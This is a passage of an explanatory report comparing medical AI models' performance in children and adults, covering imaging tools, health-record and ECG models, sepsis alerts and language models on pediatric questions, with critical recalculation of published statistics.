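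The table shows some of the comparisons. For software that outlines organs or damaged tissue, the measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the software's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

| Task | Children tested | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules on CT, traditional software | 59 patients aged 4–17 | sensitivity 83.9% | 68.4% |
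| Finding lung nodules on CT, deep learning | the same 59 patients | sensitivity 95.5% | 53.1% |
| Detecting pneumonia on X-rays | 5,856 images, ages 1–5 | AUROC 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Outlining abdominal organs on CT | 359 scans, ages 0–16 | Dice 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Outlining stroke damage on MRI, best model | 20 patients aged 1–4 | Dice 0.79 | 0.57 |

The worst results were for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. Laborie and colleagues reported sensitivity of 68% to 100% in adults and 26% to 68% in children. The children's range comes from only 89 patients, none younger than four. The 26% comes from Salman and colleagues, who tested a Siemens product on 30 adolescents, using 3 mm CT slices and counting nodules smaller than the software is designed to find. With 1 mm slices and only nodules of the intended size, sensitivity was 68%, the bottom of the adult range.

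Nodule size also affected the study by Hardie and colleagues, which supplied the first two rows of the table. The nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults, and small nodules are harder to find at any age, so part of the drop is due to case mix. The missed nodules still matter, because the patients were being scanned for known or suspected cancer. The deep learning program found 12 percentage points more of the nodules than the other program in adults but 15 points fewer in children, so a hospital that chose between them on adult results would have picked the worse one for its children.

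A drop in performance on children does not prove that children are harder to diagnose. Morcos and colleagues tested a different model, trained almost entirely on adults, on the same pneumonia images, which came from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Its AUROC was 0.74, while models that other groups had trained on children scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same dataset. The models trained on children had an advantage if they learned from images taken at the same hospital, but their results suggest that the X-rays contain much more information about pneumonia than the adult-trained models used.

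Laborie and colleagues rated each study's risk of bias with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for diagnostic studies, plus some criteria for AI. The most frequent problem was that the tool came from adult data. The studies set out to test such tools, and the reviewers expected from the start to rate them all at high risk for this, so it is little help in judging their quality. The ratings for patient selection are more useful. Most studies were at high risk because they used a single hospital, a highly selected set of patients or a narrow age band. The expert readings were generally sound, although a few studies relied on a single unblinded reader.

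Some of the 20 studies also cover the same children. Laborie and colleagues identify three groups of children that appear in more than one paper, which leaves 16 datasets. The paper's tables contain three more overlaps. Two pneumonia studies used the Guangzhou images, two studies of outlining organs used the same 359 public CT scans, and two studies of outlining lungs appear to share 161 X-rays. That leaves about 13 separate groups of children, so the 18 papers that found a drop are not all independent.

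### False alarms for enlarged hearts

The drop is easiest to follow year by year in the experiment on enlarged hearts mentioned earlier. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, and published a revised version in *Nature Health* in April 2026. They trained a separate model on each of four public collections of chest X-rays, one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. Nearly all the patients were adults.

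For each model, they chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on images from its own collection. They then ran all four models on healthy adults the models had not seen and on healthy children aged 0 to 10, so every alert was a false positive. The children's X-rays came from VinBigData's *VinDr-PCXR*, a set of 9,125 studies from a pediatric hospital in Vietnam.

Younger children had more false positives, whichever dataset the model was trained on, while false positives among adults followed no consistent pattern with age. Lu, Hua and Erdman, three of the researchers, wrote in a blog post with the same title as the preprint that the error rate was as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1. Children under two also had the most false positives in the published version, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), a summary from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital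 where Erdman works.

After adjusting for differences between the models, Erdman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between age and the false positive rate. A correlation of −1 would mean that the rate falls in a straight line as children get older. The correlation doesn't measure how steep the decline is, so a fall from 12% to 8% could produce the same value as a fall from 50% to 5%.

The likely cause is that young children have relatively large hearts. Radiologists accept a larger ratio of heart width to chest width in children, but models trained on adults flag healthy infants. Erdman and colleagues also tested whether differences in image contrast caused the false positives, but matching the contrast did not remove them. AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* reports that the published paper confirms this. Differences between hospitals cannot explain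 the trend, since all the children came from one hospital, but they could explain part of the gap between these children and, for example, American adults.

The experiment cannot produce an AUROC or a sensitivity, because a test set of healthy children contains nobody with the condition. It therefore cannot distinguish between two kinds of failure. In the first, every infant's score is too high by the same amount, as in the earlier example of shifted scores, and a higher threshold solves the problem. In the second, infants with enlarged hearts score no higher than healthy ones, and no threshold helps. The first is more likely, because a heart that is too large for an infant should look larger still to a model trained on adults. Only X-rays of infants with enlarged hearts could show which failure occurred.

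### A commercial chest X-ray tool

Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* and included sick children, so they could measure its AUROC. The developer trained the software on 262,445 adult X-rays, and it has European clearance for patients aged 14 and over. The paper lists Lunit among the authors' affiliations but states that the company had no part in the study design, data collection or analysis.

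The researchers started with 1,000 consecutive children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany, and excluded 42 because of poor images. They left out children under two, whose anatomy and diseases often differ, so the study did not cover the ages at which adult tools usually perform worst. A radiologist read each X-ray with access to laboratory results, CT scans and the child's history. Where this reading disagreed with the original hospital report, two radiologists decided together.

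The table shows results at the adult threshold, a score of 15 out of 100, for any of seven findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. The numbers of children with a finding are estimated from the other published figures.

| | Ages 2–6 | Ages 7–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 509 | 449 |
| Children with a finding | about 142 | about 58 |
| AUROC (95% CI) | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) |
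| Sensitivity | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 57.0% | 56.8% |

The two AUROC intervals meet at 0.94. Each child contributed one X-ray to one age group, so the rule for independent groups applies. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.015 and 0.010:

SE(gap) = √(0.0153² + 0.0102²) = 0.018

The gap is 0.05, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.09. The software almost certainly ranks older children more accurately, but the gap could be small. Agarwal and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, whereas these rounded figures give about 0.007. Rounding could explain the discrepancy.

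The gap in specificity matters more on a ward. Of every 100 children without a finding, the software flagged 26 in the younger group and 10 in the older one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it sometimes mistakes the thymus, a gland in the upper chest that shows up in young children, for an enlarged heart. Yet the share of correct alerts was 57% in both groups, because findings were about twice as common in the younger children. An audit that reported only positive predictive value would have missed the gap. (The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 82.3% for the older group, but in the results section those figures belong to all 958 children.)

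The software's performance also varied by finding, despite an overall AUROC of 0.94. It detected only 10 of 24 cases of atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung). It found eight of the nine children with lung nodules but raised false nodule alerts for 61 others. Agarwal and colleagues warn against assuming that the results apply to tuberculosis, which looks different on children's X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* covers a 2026 narrative review in which sensitivity for tuberculosis in children was as low as 19%.

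### A thyroid tool with 36% specificity

In *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (2023), Yang, Page and colleagues tested software from Duke University that estimates from an ultrasound image whether a thyroid nodule, or lump, is cancerous. The study included 139 patients aged 21 or under. Biopsy or surgery had shown that 56 of the nodules were malignant and 83 benign. The software flagged 53 of the 83 benign nodules, giving it a specificity of 36%.

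Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label*, a policy article, presents this figure as a notable example of adult software failing in children. It does not mention the software's results in adults or radiologists' results on the same nodules. Buda (2020), who led the software's development, gives the adult results in *Deep learning matches performance of radiologists in diagnosis of thyroid nodules*.

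| Reader | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | adults, 99 nodules | 87% | 52% |
| Software | 139 children and young adults | 87.5% | 36.1% |
| Radiologists, overall impression | the same 139 | 58.3% | 79.9% |
| Radiologists, using a scoring system | the same 139 | 85.1% | 50.6% |

The software also flagged many benign nodules in adults, so the drop in specificity associated with age is 16 percentage points. According to AuntMinnie's *Deep learning comparable to rads for thyroid management*, 15% of the adult nodules were malignant, so about 84 were benign. The 95% interval for the drop therefore runs from about 1 to 31 points. The apparently stable sensitivity is even less certain, because the adult figure is based on detecting about 13 of 15 cancers, with an interval from about 62% to 96%.

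Selective testing could also have lowered the specificity, because a study of biopsied nodules leaves out many benign ones that software would easily classify correctly. Among the young patients, 40% of nodules were malignant, compared with 15% among the adults, so doctors had probably selected the two groups differently.

The study also provides little evidence about young children. The median age was 17.5, and a quarter of the patients were over 19. Many hospital studies would have counted those patients as adults.

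### Studies that found no drop

Ha and colleagues (2025), one of the two exceptions in the review by Laborie and colleagues, also studied thyroid nodules. They tested a commercial product, AI-Thyroid, on 128 patients under 18 at hospitals in South Korea and the United States. Its AUROC was 0.913 to 0.929, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier adult studies.

Several differences could explain why Ha and colleagues and Yang and colleagues reached opposite conclusions. The Duke team trained its software on 1,278 nodules, about 10% of them malignant, while AI-Thyroid's earlier validation in adults used large datasets from many hospitals. The studies also used different measures. Yang and colleagues reported specificity at fixed risk levels, which falls if every score shifts upward, while AUROC would not change. The patients in Ha and colleagues' study were 15.5 years old on average, and an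 adolescent's thyroid is probably similar to an adult's.

Chen and colleagues (2024), the other exception, tested software that outlines organs in the head and neck before radiotherapy. They found no significant difference between adults and children, but only 26 of the 98 patients were children. The head also reaches nearly adult size earlier than the rest of the body, which may make it easier for the software to work across ages. When patients lay in unusual positions, the software failed at all ages, with Dice scores for some organs of 0.1 or less.

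A study by Bermudez and colleagues (2020) arguably belongs with these two. Their adult-trained model for outlining brain regions had a Dice score of 0.82 in children aged two to four, higher than the 0.72 to 0.76 reported for adults. But different experts drew the reference outlines for the two groups, so the scores do not show that the model works better in children.

### What improved the results

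#### A new threshold

Agarwal and colleagues found that 44.5 was the best threshold for their patients, compared with 15 for adults. Specificity rose from 82.3% to 92.4% and sensitivity fell from 87.5% to 80.0%. Among the 958 children, the higher threshold avoided about 76 false alerts but missed 15 more children with a finding. The change mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, because the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose by only 2.6 points, even though the researchers chose the threshold to maximize that sum on the same children.

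Shin and colleagues (2024) used a more reliable method on the same Lunit product in South Korea. They chose thresholds on 2,630 children's X-rays and tested them on 4,727 others. The best thresholds were lower than the adult value, at 11 for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), 14 for consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills part of the lung, and 6 for fluid around the lungs. In children under two, the software detected only half of the collapsed lungs with the adult threshold and 60% with the new one, even though the AUROC for every finding was at least 0.97 across all ages.

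The two studies moved the threshold in opposite directions. One likely reason is that Agarwal and colleagues set a single threshold for all findings, including enlarged hearts, which produce many false alarms in young children. Shin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each finding and left out enlarged hearts. Before adopting a pediatric threshold from a paper, a hospital should therefore check that it will use the software in the same way as the study did.

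#### Switching off one finding

In an earlier study of 2,273 children's X-rays, Shin and colleagues (2022) raised the software's accuracy from 87.5% to 89.5% by ignoring its alerts for enlarged hearts, according to HealthITAnalytics. When they also excluded the youngest children, who accounted for 81.5% of the errors, accuracy reached 96.9%, close to the 97% to 99% that the manufacturer reports for adults. Most of the improvement thus came from not using the software on infants, which protects them from its errors but gives them no benefit. Agarwal and colleagues note that the study's radiologist saw the software's output while judging the images, which may have made the radiologist and the software agree more often.

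#### Retraining with children's images

Retraining produced the largest gains, mainly in the youngest children. The table gives Dice scores from three studies in the review, before and after researchers adapted the software.

| Task and age | Adult version | Adapted version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs on X-ray, under 2 | 0.37 | 0.86 | fitted the lung model to children's lungs |
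| Lungs on X-ray, 11–17 | 0.94 | 0.95 | the same |
| Seven organs on CT, 0–2 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.79 or higher | trained on adults and children together |
| Brain regions on MRI, 2–4 | 0.82 | 0.89 | retrained on adults and children together |

Retraining on children alone can make a model worse for adults. In the brain study, the adult Dice score fell from 0.715 to 0.698 after retraining on children only, and to 0.704 when the researchers mixed in adult images. In children, the mixed version did almost as well as the children-only version (0.89 and 0.90). In the CT study, adding children's scans did not significantly change the results in adults.

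These gains are all in outlining organs, where any child's scan can be used for training once an expert has drawn the outlines. Software that detects disease needs images of sick children, and public image collections contain few children of any kind. Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial product themselves, so they may only be able to change its threshold or restrict its use.

### Missing adults, single hospitals and newborns

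About half of the 20 studies in the review tested no adults and either took adult figures from elsewhere or gave none. Laborie and colleagues point out that the great majority of radiology models lose some performance on images from a new source, whatever the patients' age. If an AUROC falls from 0.95 in adults at one hospital to 0.82 in children at another, some of the drop may therefore come from the change of hospital. Running the software on adults and children from the same hospital, with the same scanners and expert readers, would separate the effect of age from the effect of a new source. Chen and colleagues took both groups from one center, and theirs is one of the studies that found no drop.

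Half of the 16 datasets each came from a single center, so one hospital's scanners or referral habits could account for part of a result. All were retrospective, so researchers can use them to count the software's errors but not to tell whether a doctor would have noticed those errors or whether a child would have come to harm.

These studies rarely report newborns as a separate group. The youngest age band usually runs from birth to about two years, so it combines babies a few days old with toddlers who can stand for an X-ray. The average for this band probably overstates the software's performance in newborns. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* describes a broader version of this grouping problem, in which many AI systems treat all children as one category.

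Laborie and colleagues also found no original study of triage software, which decides which scans a radiologist reads first. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned that triage software trained on adults could give important findings in children too low a priority and delay their treatment.

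## Models reading health records and body signals, tested by age

Among models that read health records, heart tracings or lung sounds, some do worse in younger patients and others do better. Imaging software built for adults, by contrast, usually does worse in children.

### One model, several age bands

Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, used the records of 17,122 patients to predict who would soon need urgent mental health care. Every week the model scores each patient's risk of a crisis beginning within 28 days, using details such as earlier crises, missed appointments and diagnoses. Its AUROC was 0.797 overall, 0.743 (95% CI 0.718–0.767) in patients under 18, 0.840 (0.820–0.859) at ages 65 to 74, and between 0.782 and 0.796 in every other age band.

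The youngest patients in the data were 16, so "under 18" means 16 and 17, and the study provides no evidence about children. The gap from the lowest of the other age bands is about 0.04 (interval roughly 0.01 to 0.07). The true interval may be wider, because the published intervals come from the spread over 25 test evaluations, not from resampling patients, and the model scores each patient many times.

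Short records probably do not explain the teenagers' result, because the AUROC for patients who had first visited within the past six months was 0.794, close to the average. The AUROC was much lower, at 0.617, for patients whose records had no new entry for a year or more. Case mix may explain the high AUROC among older patients. The model did best on organic disorders (AUROC 0.890), the diagnostic group that includes dementia, and these are most common in old age.

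In Akbasli and Serin's lung-sound study, described earlier, the model missed more abnormal sounds in older children, although its AUROC hardly changed with age. The length of the sounds may explain this. Physicians had marked the start and end of each sound, and 71% of the abnormal ones were in the shortest third. The model detected 89% of abnormal sounds in that third and 53% in the longest third, while specificity rose from 87% to 98%. Older children breathe more slowly, so their breath sounds probably last longer, and a model that more readily labels short sounds abnormal would miss more of their abnormal ones.

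A separate threshold for long sounds raised sensitivity only from 53% to 68%, so shifted scores are only part of the problem. The model also classifies only sounds that a physician has already marked, so it does not yet work on unmarked recordings.

Akbasli and Serin computed their confidence intervals by resampling the children 2,000 times, keeping each child's data together. The interval for the overall AUROC of 0.95 was 0.94 to 0.96, and they consider even this somewhat narrow. They trained the model five times, each time testing it on a different fifth of the children, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

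#### Sixteen deaths in Tanzania

Perez de Souza, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Predicting Rare Outcomes*, found that their models predicted death in hospital better in children than in adults. They trained the models on injured patients of all ages at a referral hospital in Moshi, Tanzania, using age, vital signs and level of consciousness. Because age was an input, the models could use heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure differently at different ages. The three best models had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 in the 220 children in the test set and 0.71 to 0.74 in the 1,146 adults.

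The results table does not give the number of deaths among the 220 children, but the sensitivities imply there were 16. Two models detected 75% of the deaths and one detected 81%, which fits 12 and 13 out of 16. That total also fits the 6.8% death rate among all the children in the registry.

The highest AUROC, 0.84 in children, is based on 16 deaths and 204 survivors. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.063, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.96. The same model's AUROC in adults was 0.74, based on about 50 deaths, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.82. The difference of 0.10 has an interval of −0.05 to 0.25, so the model may be no better in children than in adults.

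The paper's abstract reports the opposite, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.08 lower in children. It also gives the number of patients as 5,635, but the results section gives 4,922. The table is more credible because its figures are consistent with each other. Detecting 12 of 16 deaths with 51 false alerts among 204 survivors gives the published positive predictive value of 19%.

The registries also differed in how recent an injury had to be, with a limit of one month for children and 24 hours for adults.

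### Training on adults and children together

Perez de Souza and colleagues asked whether adding adult records would improve predictions for children. They concluded that it did not, but their tables cover only models trained on both groups, so readers cannot see how a model trained on children alone would have performed.

Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues (2022), in *Combining adult with pediatric patient data*, made that comparison at Duke University's hospitals. They collected records of 42,209 planned operations, about 94% of them on adults, and predicted which patients would need intensive care or a ventilator afterward. They trained each type of model once on 1,815 children and once on 27,182 patients of all ages, including those children, then tested every version on a separate 894 children. They counted anyone aged 18 or younger as a child.

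Sabharwal and colleagues used three methods. The first, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which divides patients by one characteristic after another. A tree can divide them by age first and then use different risk factors for children and adults. The second, LASSO, is a form of regression that gives each risk factor a single weight for all patients. The third adds terms to LASSO that let each weight change with age.

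| Outcome | Method | AUROC, trained on children only | AUROC, trained on all ages | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Random forest | 0.945 | 0.942 | no |
| Intensive care | LASSO | 0.930 | 0.911 | yes |
| Intensive care | LASSO with age terms | 0.932 | 0.917 | yes |
| Ventilator | Random forest | 0.851 | 0.862 | no |
| Ventilator | LASSO | 0.860 | 0.821 | yes |
| Ventilator | LASSO with age terms | 0.860 | 0.838 | no |

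Adding adults to the training data made LASSO worse for children but made no clear difference to the random forest. Adults outnumbered children about 14 to 1, and LASSO gives each risk factor a single weight, so it mostly fits adults, whose risks are different. The random forest's most important predictors of intensive care were heart valve and coronary bypass operations when it was trained on all ages, and surgical specialty, weight and height when it was trained on children alone.

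Sabharwal and colleagues describe the two random forests as equally accurate, but the evidence is weaker for ventilation. The published sensitivities imply that about 85 of the test children needed a ventilator, and the intervals around both AUROCs run from about 0.81 to 0.90.

The thresholds did not carry over as well as the ranking. For ventilation, the researchers set a high-risk threshold at which half of the flagged patients should need a ventilator. Among the test children, 46% of those flagged by the pediatric random forest needed one, compared with only 36% of those flagged by the random forest trained on all ages. A hospital that trains a model on all ages should therefore still use children's data to choose its thresholds for children.

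#### Adapting a model from another hospital

A children's hospital can also start from a model that another hospital has trained. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. A foundation model is a large model that learns general patterns from many records before being trained for a particular task. Stanford Medicine had trained this one on the records of 2.57 million patients. Guo and colleagues used it at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, whose 37,960 inpatients had a median age of seven.

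The model turns each patient's history into a list of numbers. The researchers used SickKids patients to fit a simple regression on those numbers for each of eight outcomes, such as death in hospital, a long stay or low blood sugar. In a second version, they first continued the model's general training on SickKids records. They compared both versions with a conventional machine learning model trained only on SickKids records. They also tested a foundation model built on records from a Boston hospital, where the median patient age was 56.

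| Model, tested on SickKids patients | Mean AUROC over eight outcomes |
|---|---|
| Conventional model trained at SickKids | 0.855 |
| Boston foundation model, unchanged | 0.851 |
| Boston foundation model, further trained at SickKids | 0.886 |
| Stanford foundation model, unchanged | 0.880 |
| Stanford foundation model, further trained at SickKids | 0.901 |
| Foundation model built entirely at SickKids | 0.899 |

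The unchanged Stanford model was not significantly better than the conventional one, but the further trained version was, with a gain of 0.044 (95% CI 0.013–0.099). Stanford also runs a children's hospital, so its records probably include children and its model is not strictly an adult model. The Boston model is closer to a test of moving from adults to children. It scored about 0.05 lower than the foundation model built at SickKids, and further training on SickKids records recovered most of the loss. The loss was at least as large in the other direction, where the SickKids model had a mean AUROC of 0.78 on the Boston patients, compared with 0.85 for Boston's own model.

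Nearly half of the adapted Stanford model's average improvement comes from one rare outcome, low blood sodium, which only 92 of the 37,960 children had. Without this outcome, the average improvement would be about 0.03. The conventional model's AUROC for low sodium was 0.783, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.96. For long stays, the conventional model was better (0.866 against 0.839).

The adapted model needed little local data. After further training on 10% of the SickKids records, its performance did not differ significantly from that of the foundation model built on all of them. It also matched the conventional model's average performance with 128 labeled examples per outcome, half of them from patients who had the outcome. But only about 0.6% of the SickKids patients died in hospital, and at that rate a hospital would need roughly 11,000 admissions to find 64 deaths.

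### Heart models built on adults

Adult models have limited use in children partly because children's heart tracings differ from adults' in rate, voltage and the timing of each beat, according to *Knowledge-Guided Cross-Modal Fusion for Adult-to-Pediatric ECG Transfer via Label-Conditioned Contrastive Alignment* (2026). In *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence*, Karabayir and Akbilgic (2025) describe a model that was trained on more than a million tracings from a North Carolina health system, then tested on adults and children at a center in Memphis, Tennessee. The ejection fraction in the table is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber expels with each beat.

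| Condition | Adult cases | AUROC in adults (95% CI) | Child cases | AUROC in children (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction below 40% | 1,320 | 0.92 (0.91–0.92) | 60 | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) |
| Ejection fraction 40–49% | 707 | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) | 45 | 0.71 (0.65–0.79) |
| Heart failure with ejection fraction of 50% or more | 1,336 | 0.73 (0.72–0.74) | 37 | 0.64 (0.56–0.74) |

The model was better at finding the weakest hearts in children than in adults, by 0.05 (interval about 0.03 to 0.07). For the middle group, it did better in adults by 0.05, but this could be chance (interval about −0.02 to 0.12). For the third condition, the gap is 0.09, and its interval just reaches zero.

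The 0.97 figure may be too high. The children with the weakest hearts averaged 12.8 years old, and those without any of the conditions averaged 8.7. Tracings change with age, so the model may have separated some of these children by age, much as the blood-culture model separated adults from children. Comparing children of similar ages would test this, but 60 cases are too few to split into many age bands.

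Models trained on children do not seem to do better at the same task. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Electrocardiography*, a review, describes a model trained on 92,377 children's ECG tracings that detected weakness in the heart's main chamber with an AUROC above 0.92. A related model for patients born with heart defects had an AUROC of at least 0.87. These studies used different patients and definitions, so the models cannot be ranked by AUROC.

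Reddy, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Video-Based Deep Learning for Automated Assessment of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, retrained EchoNet-Dynamic, a model that estimates ejection fraction from adult heart ultrasound videos, on 4,467 examinations of 1,958 children. When both versions were tested on the same children's videos, the retrained model was significantly more accurate than the adult one. Retraining a model first trained on non-medical videos worked almost as well, so the children's data seem to have mattered more than the earlier training on adult videos.

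The comparison probably favors the retrained model. Reddy and colleagues did not use the same video clip in both training and testing, but they describe no such rule for children, who had more than two examinations each on average. Training on a child's earlier examination could therefore have helped the retrained model with a later one, an advantage the adult model did not have.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the retrained model by age. The error is the average distance, in percentage points, between the model's estimate of ejection fraction and the hospital's measurement. R² is the share of the variation in ejection fraction that the model explains.

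| Age in years | Examinations | Spread of ejection fraction (standard deviation) | Error (95% CI) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 211 | 18 | 4.99 (4.37–5.97) | 0.85 |
| 1–5 | 843 | 10 | 3.42 (3.18–3.70) | 0.79 |
| 6–11 | 1,291 | 9 | 3.42 (3.21–3.61) | 0.76 |
| 12–14 | 920 | 10 | 3.79 (3.51–4.31) | 0.72 |
| 15 and over | 1,202 | 9 | 3.75 (3.55–4.10) | 0.71 |

Infants had the highest R² of any age band but also the largest average error, which matters more than R² to a doctor monitoring one infant's heart. The paper describes accuracy in infants as particularly high, but their ejection fractions varied about twice as much as older children's, and a wider spread can raise R² even when the errors are larger.

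### A sepsis alert built for children

A model built for children can also perform worse than its published results suggest. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a commercial alert in two emergency departments of a large American children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, the alert interrupted the nurse, and staff met to decide whether the child might have sepsis.

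The researchers measured performance at the threshold in use and accounted for when each alert appeared. By these measures, the model did worse than the vendor had reported. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in workflow, record keeping and patients, which make published figures hard to apply to a new hospital.

Before the alert began, these departments had 741 sepsis cases in 268,102 visits, or 0.28%. A test with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity, like the invented one described earlier, would produce about 622 correct alerts and 42,800 false ones in that many visits, so about one alert in 70 would be correct. At 99% specificity, nearly one in five would be correct. In such a department, a small loss of specificity at a new hospital can therefore add thousands of false alarms.

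Care became somewhat faster after the alert began. The average time to a first dose of antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline statistically significant change, and children received their first rapid infusion of fluid about 17 minutes sooner (95% CI 1.5–31.8). The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, which could be due to chance. Because the study compares two periods, the effect of the alert can't be separated from that of other changes. Staff also recorded sepsis in more visits afterward (0.34%), and if the extra cases were milder, the death rate would have fallen without any improvement in care.

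Other sepsis models for children have performed well on past records. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* describes models that use vital signs adjusted for age. The models performed similarly across demographic groups, but did better for children with Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, than for those with commercial insurance. A review, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for pediatric health* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.94 for these models in 1.6 million children aged two months to 18 years, so newborns were not included. The review notes that most pediatric AI studies use past records from one hospital and that many report too little about calibration or performance in subgroups.

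### Language models on pediatric questions and notes

*Are LLMs Ready for Pediatrics?* tested eight large language models released in 2024 and 2025 on the same kind of multiple-choice medical exam questions about adults (1,461 questions) and children (1,653). Five models did significantly worse on the pediatric questions, some by more than ten percentage points, and the other three did about equally well on both. One of those three, ChatGPT-4o, correctly answered 83.6% of the adult questions and 83.2% of the pediatric ones. The uncertainty interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 3 percentage points, so a large gap is unlikely.

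The adult and pediatric questions may differ in difficulty, which would create a gap even for a model that knows both fields equally well. But three models scored the same on both sets, so the pediatric questions cannot be much harder for every model. Newer models also don't always have smaller gaps. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on the pediatric questions, while the older but larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did not.

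Tests that divide childhood into age bands do not show a steady decline in performance toward the youngest. *PediatricsMQA* (Bahaj, Fadi and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,417 text questions and 2,067 image questions covering seven stages from before birth to adolescence. Most models showed no clear trend with age on the text questions, and on the image questions the models did better on newborns and infants than on adolescents. These results do not support the paper's abstract, which reports dramatic drops for younger groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the best performers, but the researchers had used it to reword the text questions and write many of the image questions, which may have helped it.

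Exam questions may soon be too easy to show gaps in performance. In *Performance of DeepSeek and GPT Models on Pediatric Board Preparation Questions*, DeepSeek-R1 answered 261 of 266 questions correctly and ChatGPT-4.5 answered 257. Tests on real patients' notes are harder and closer to clinical work.

Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, used notes from 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in California. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the notes of two children at a time and asked which child was sicker. The correct answer was the child to whom staff had assigned the more urgent level. The model was right in 73% of pairs, a figure similar to an AUROC, which is also a share of correctly ordered pairs.

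Among children in the same age band, accuracy ranged from 72% in the youngest to 79% in adolescents. Between age bands, it depended on which child was sicker:

| Sicker child | Other child | Accuracy (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| infant | adolescent | 89% (87–90%) |
| adolescent | infant | 52% (50–53%) |

The results would look like this if the model rated every infant as somewhat sicker than the notes justify. As with the shifted scores described earlier, the ranking among infants would not change, so auditing each age band separately would miss the problem. But infants and adolescents share a waiting-room queue, so a seriously ill adolescent could wait behind a healthier infant.

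The staff's ratings probably do not cause this pattern. Earlier research found that staff tend to overrate the urgency of younger children, so the model favors younger children even compared with ratings that already favor them. When Narang and colleagues checked which child in each pair the hospital later admitted, the staff's urgency levels were correct for 91% of pairs and the model for 85%. For deaths within 30 days, the model did at least as well as the staff's levels, but only 217 pairs were available.

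Narang and colleagues report that the model was less accurate on children than an older model had been on adults in a study with a similar design. The mix of pairs could explain part of that difference. Half of their pairs matched an "urgent" child with a "less urgent" one, the two most common levels. The model was right in 65% of those pairs and 78% of the rest.

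## Intensive care, wards, emergency departments and clinics compared

Few audits compare intensive care patients with outpatients directly. Sepsis alerts are used in hospitals, so audits of them cover emergency departments, wards and ICUs but not clinics. Models that interpret electrocardiograms are used in clinics too, but the audit of one such model described below groups ICU patients with ward patients. In most of the partial comparisons, the model ranks patients less accurately in settings with sicker patients.

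### Sepsis alerts by unit

Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 adult visits to nine hospitals in the northeastern United States between March and August 2024. The hospitals had trained the model on about 250,000 of their own earlier visits. In 68% of the test visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and 5,832 test visits (2.9%) met the Sepsis-3 definition.

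The AUROCs given earlier, for sepsis that began within eight hours of a score, are 0.90 (95% interval 0.89–0.90) in the emergency department, 0.82 (0.82–0.83) on the wards and 0.76 (0.75–0.77) in the ICU.

These intervals are very narrow for a model that scores each patient every 15 minutes. Dutta and colleagues accounted for the many scores per patient by resampling whole visits and allowing for patients who came more than once, but a rough check still raises doubt about the intervals. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes one score per patient, intervals this narrow would need at least 1,300 sepsis cases in the ICU and 2,500 on the wards, even after allowing for rounding. Together, these would make up about two thirds of all cases, yet half of all cases began within about four hours of arrival, when most patients were probably still in the emergency department.

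The extra precision could arise because averaging many scores from one patient removes some noise, and because a patient who moves during the eight hours before sepsis counts in two units. This uncertainty hardly matters because the gaps are large. Even if the intervals were three times as wide, the interval for the 0.06 gap between wards and ICU would still exclude zero.

The definition of sepsis matters more. Dutta and colleagues also gave each visit a single score, grouped the visits by type, and repeated the analysis with three definitions of sepsis. The table shows the AUROC, with the number of sepsis cases in brackets.

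| Type of visit | Sepsis-3 | Hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, then home | 0.92 (374) | 0.96 (44) | 0.98 (6) |
| Emergency department, then admission | 0.75 (4,328) | 0.84 (1,950) | 0.69 (3,020) |
| Direct admission | 0.80 (919) | 0.82 (317) | 0.67 (655) |
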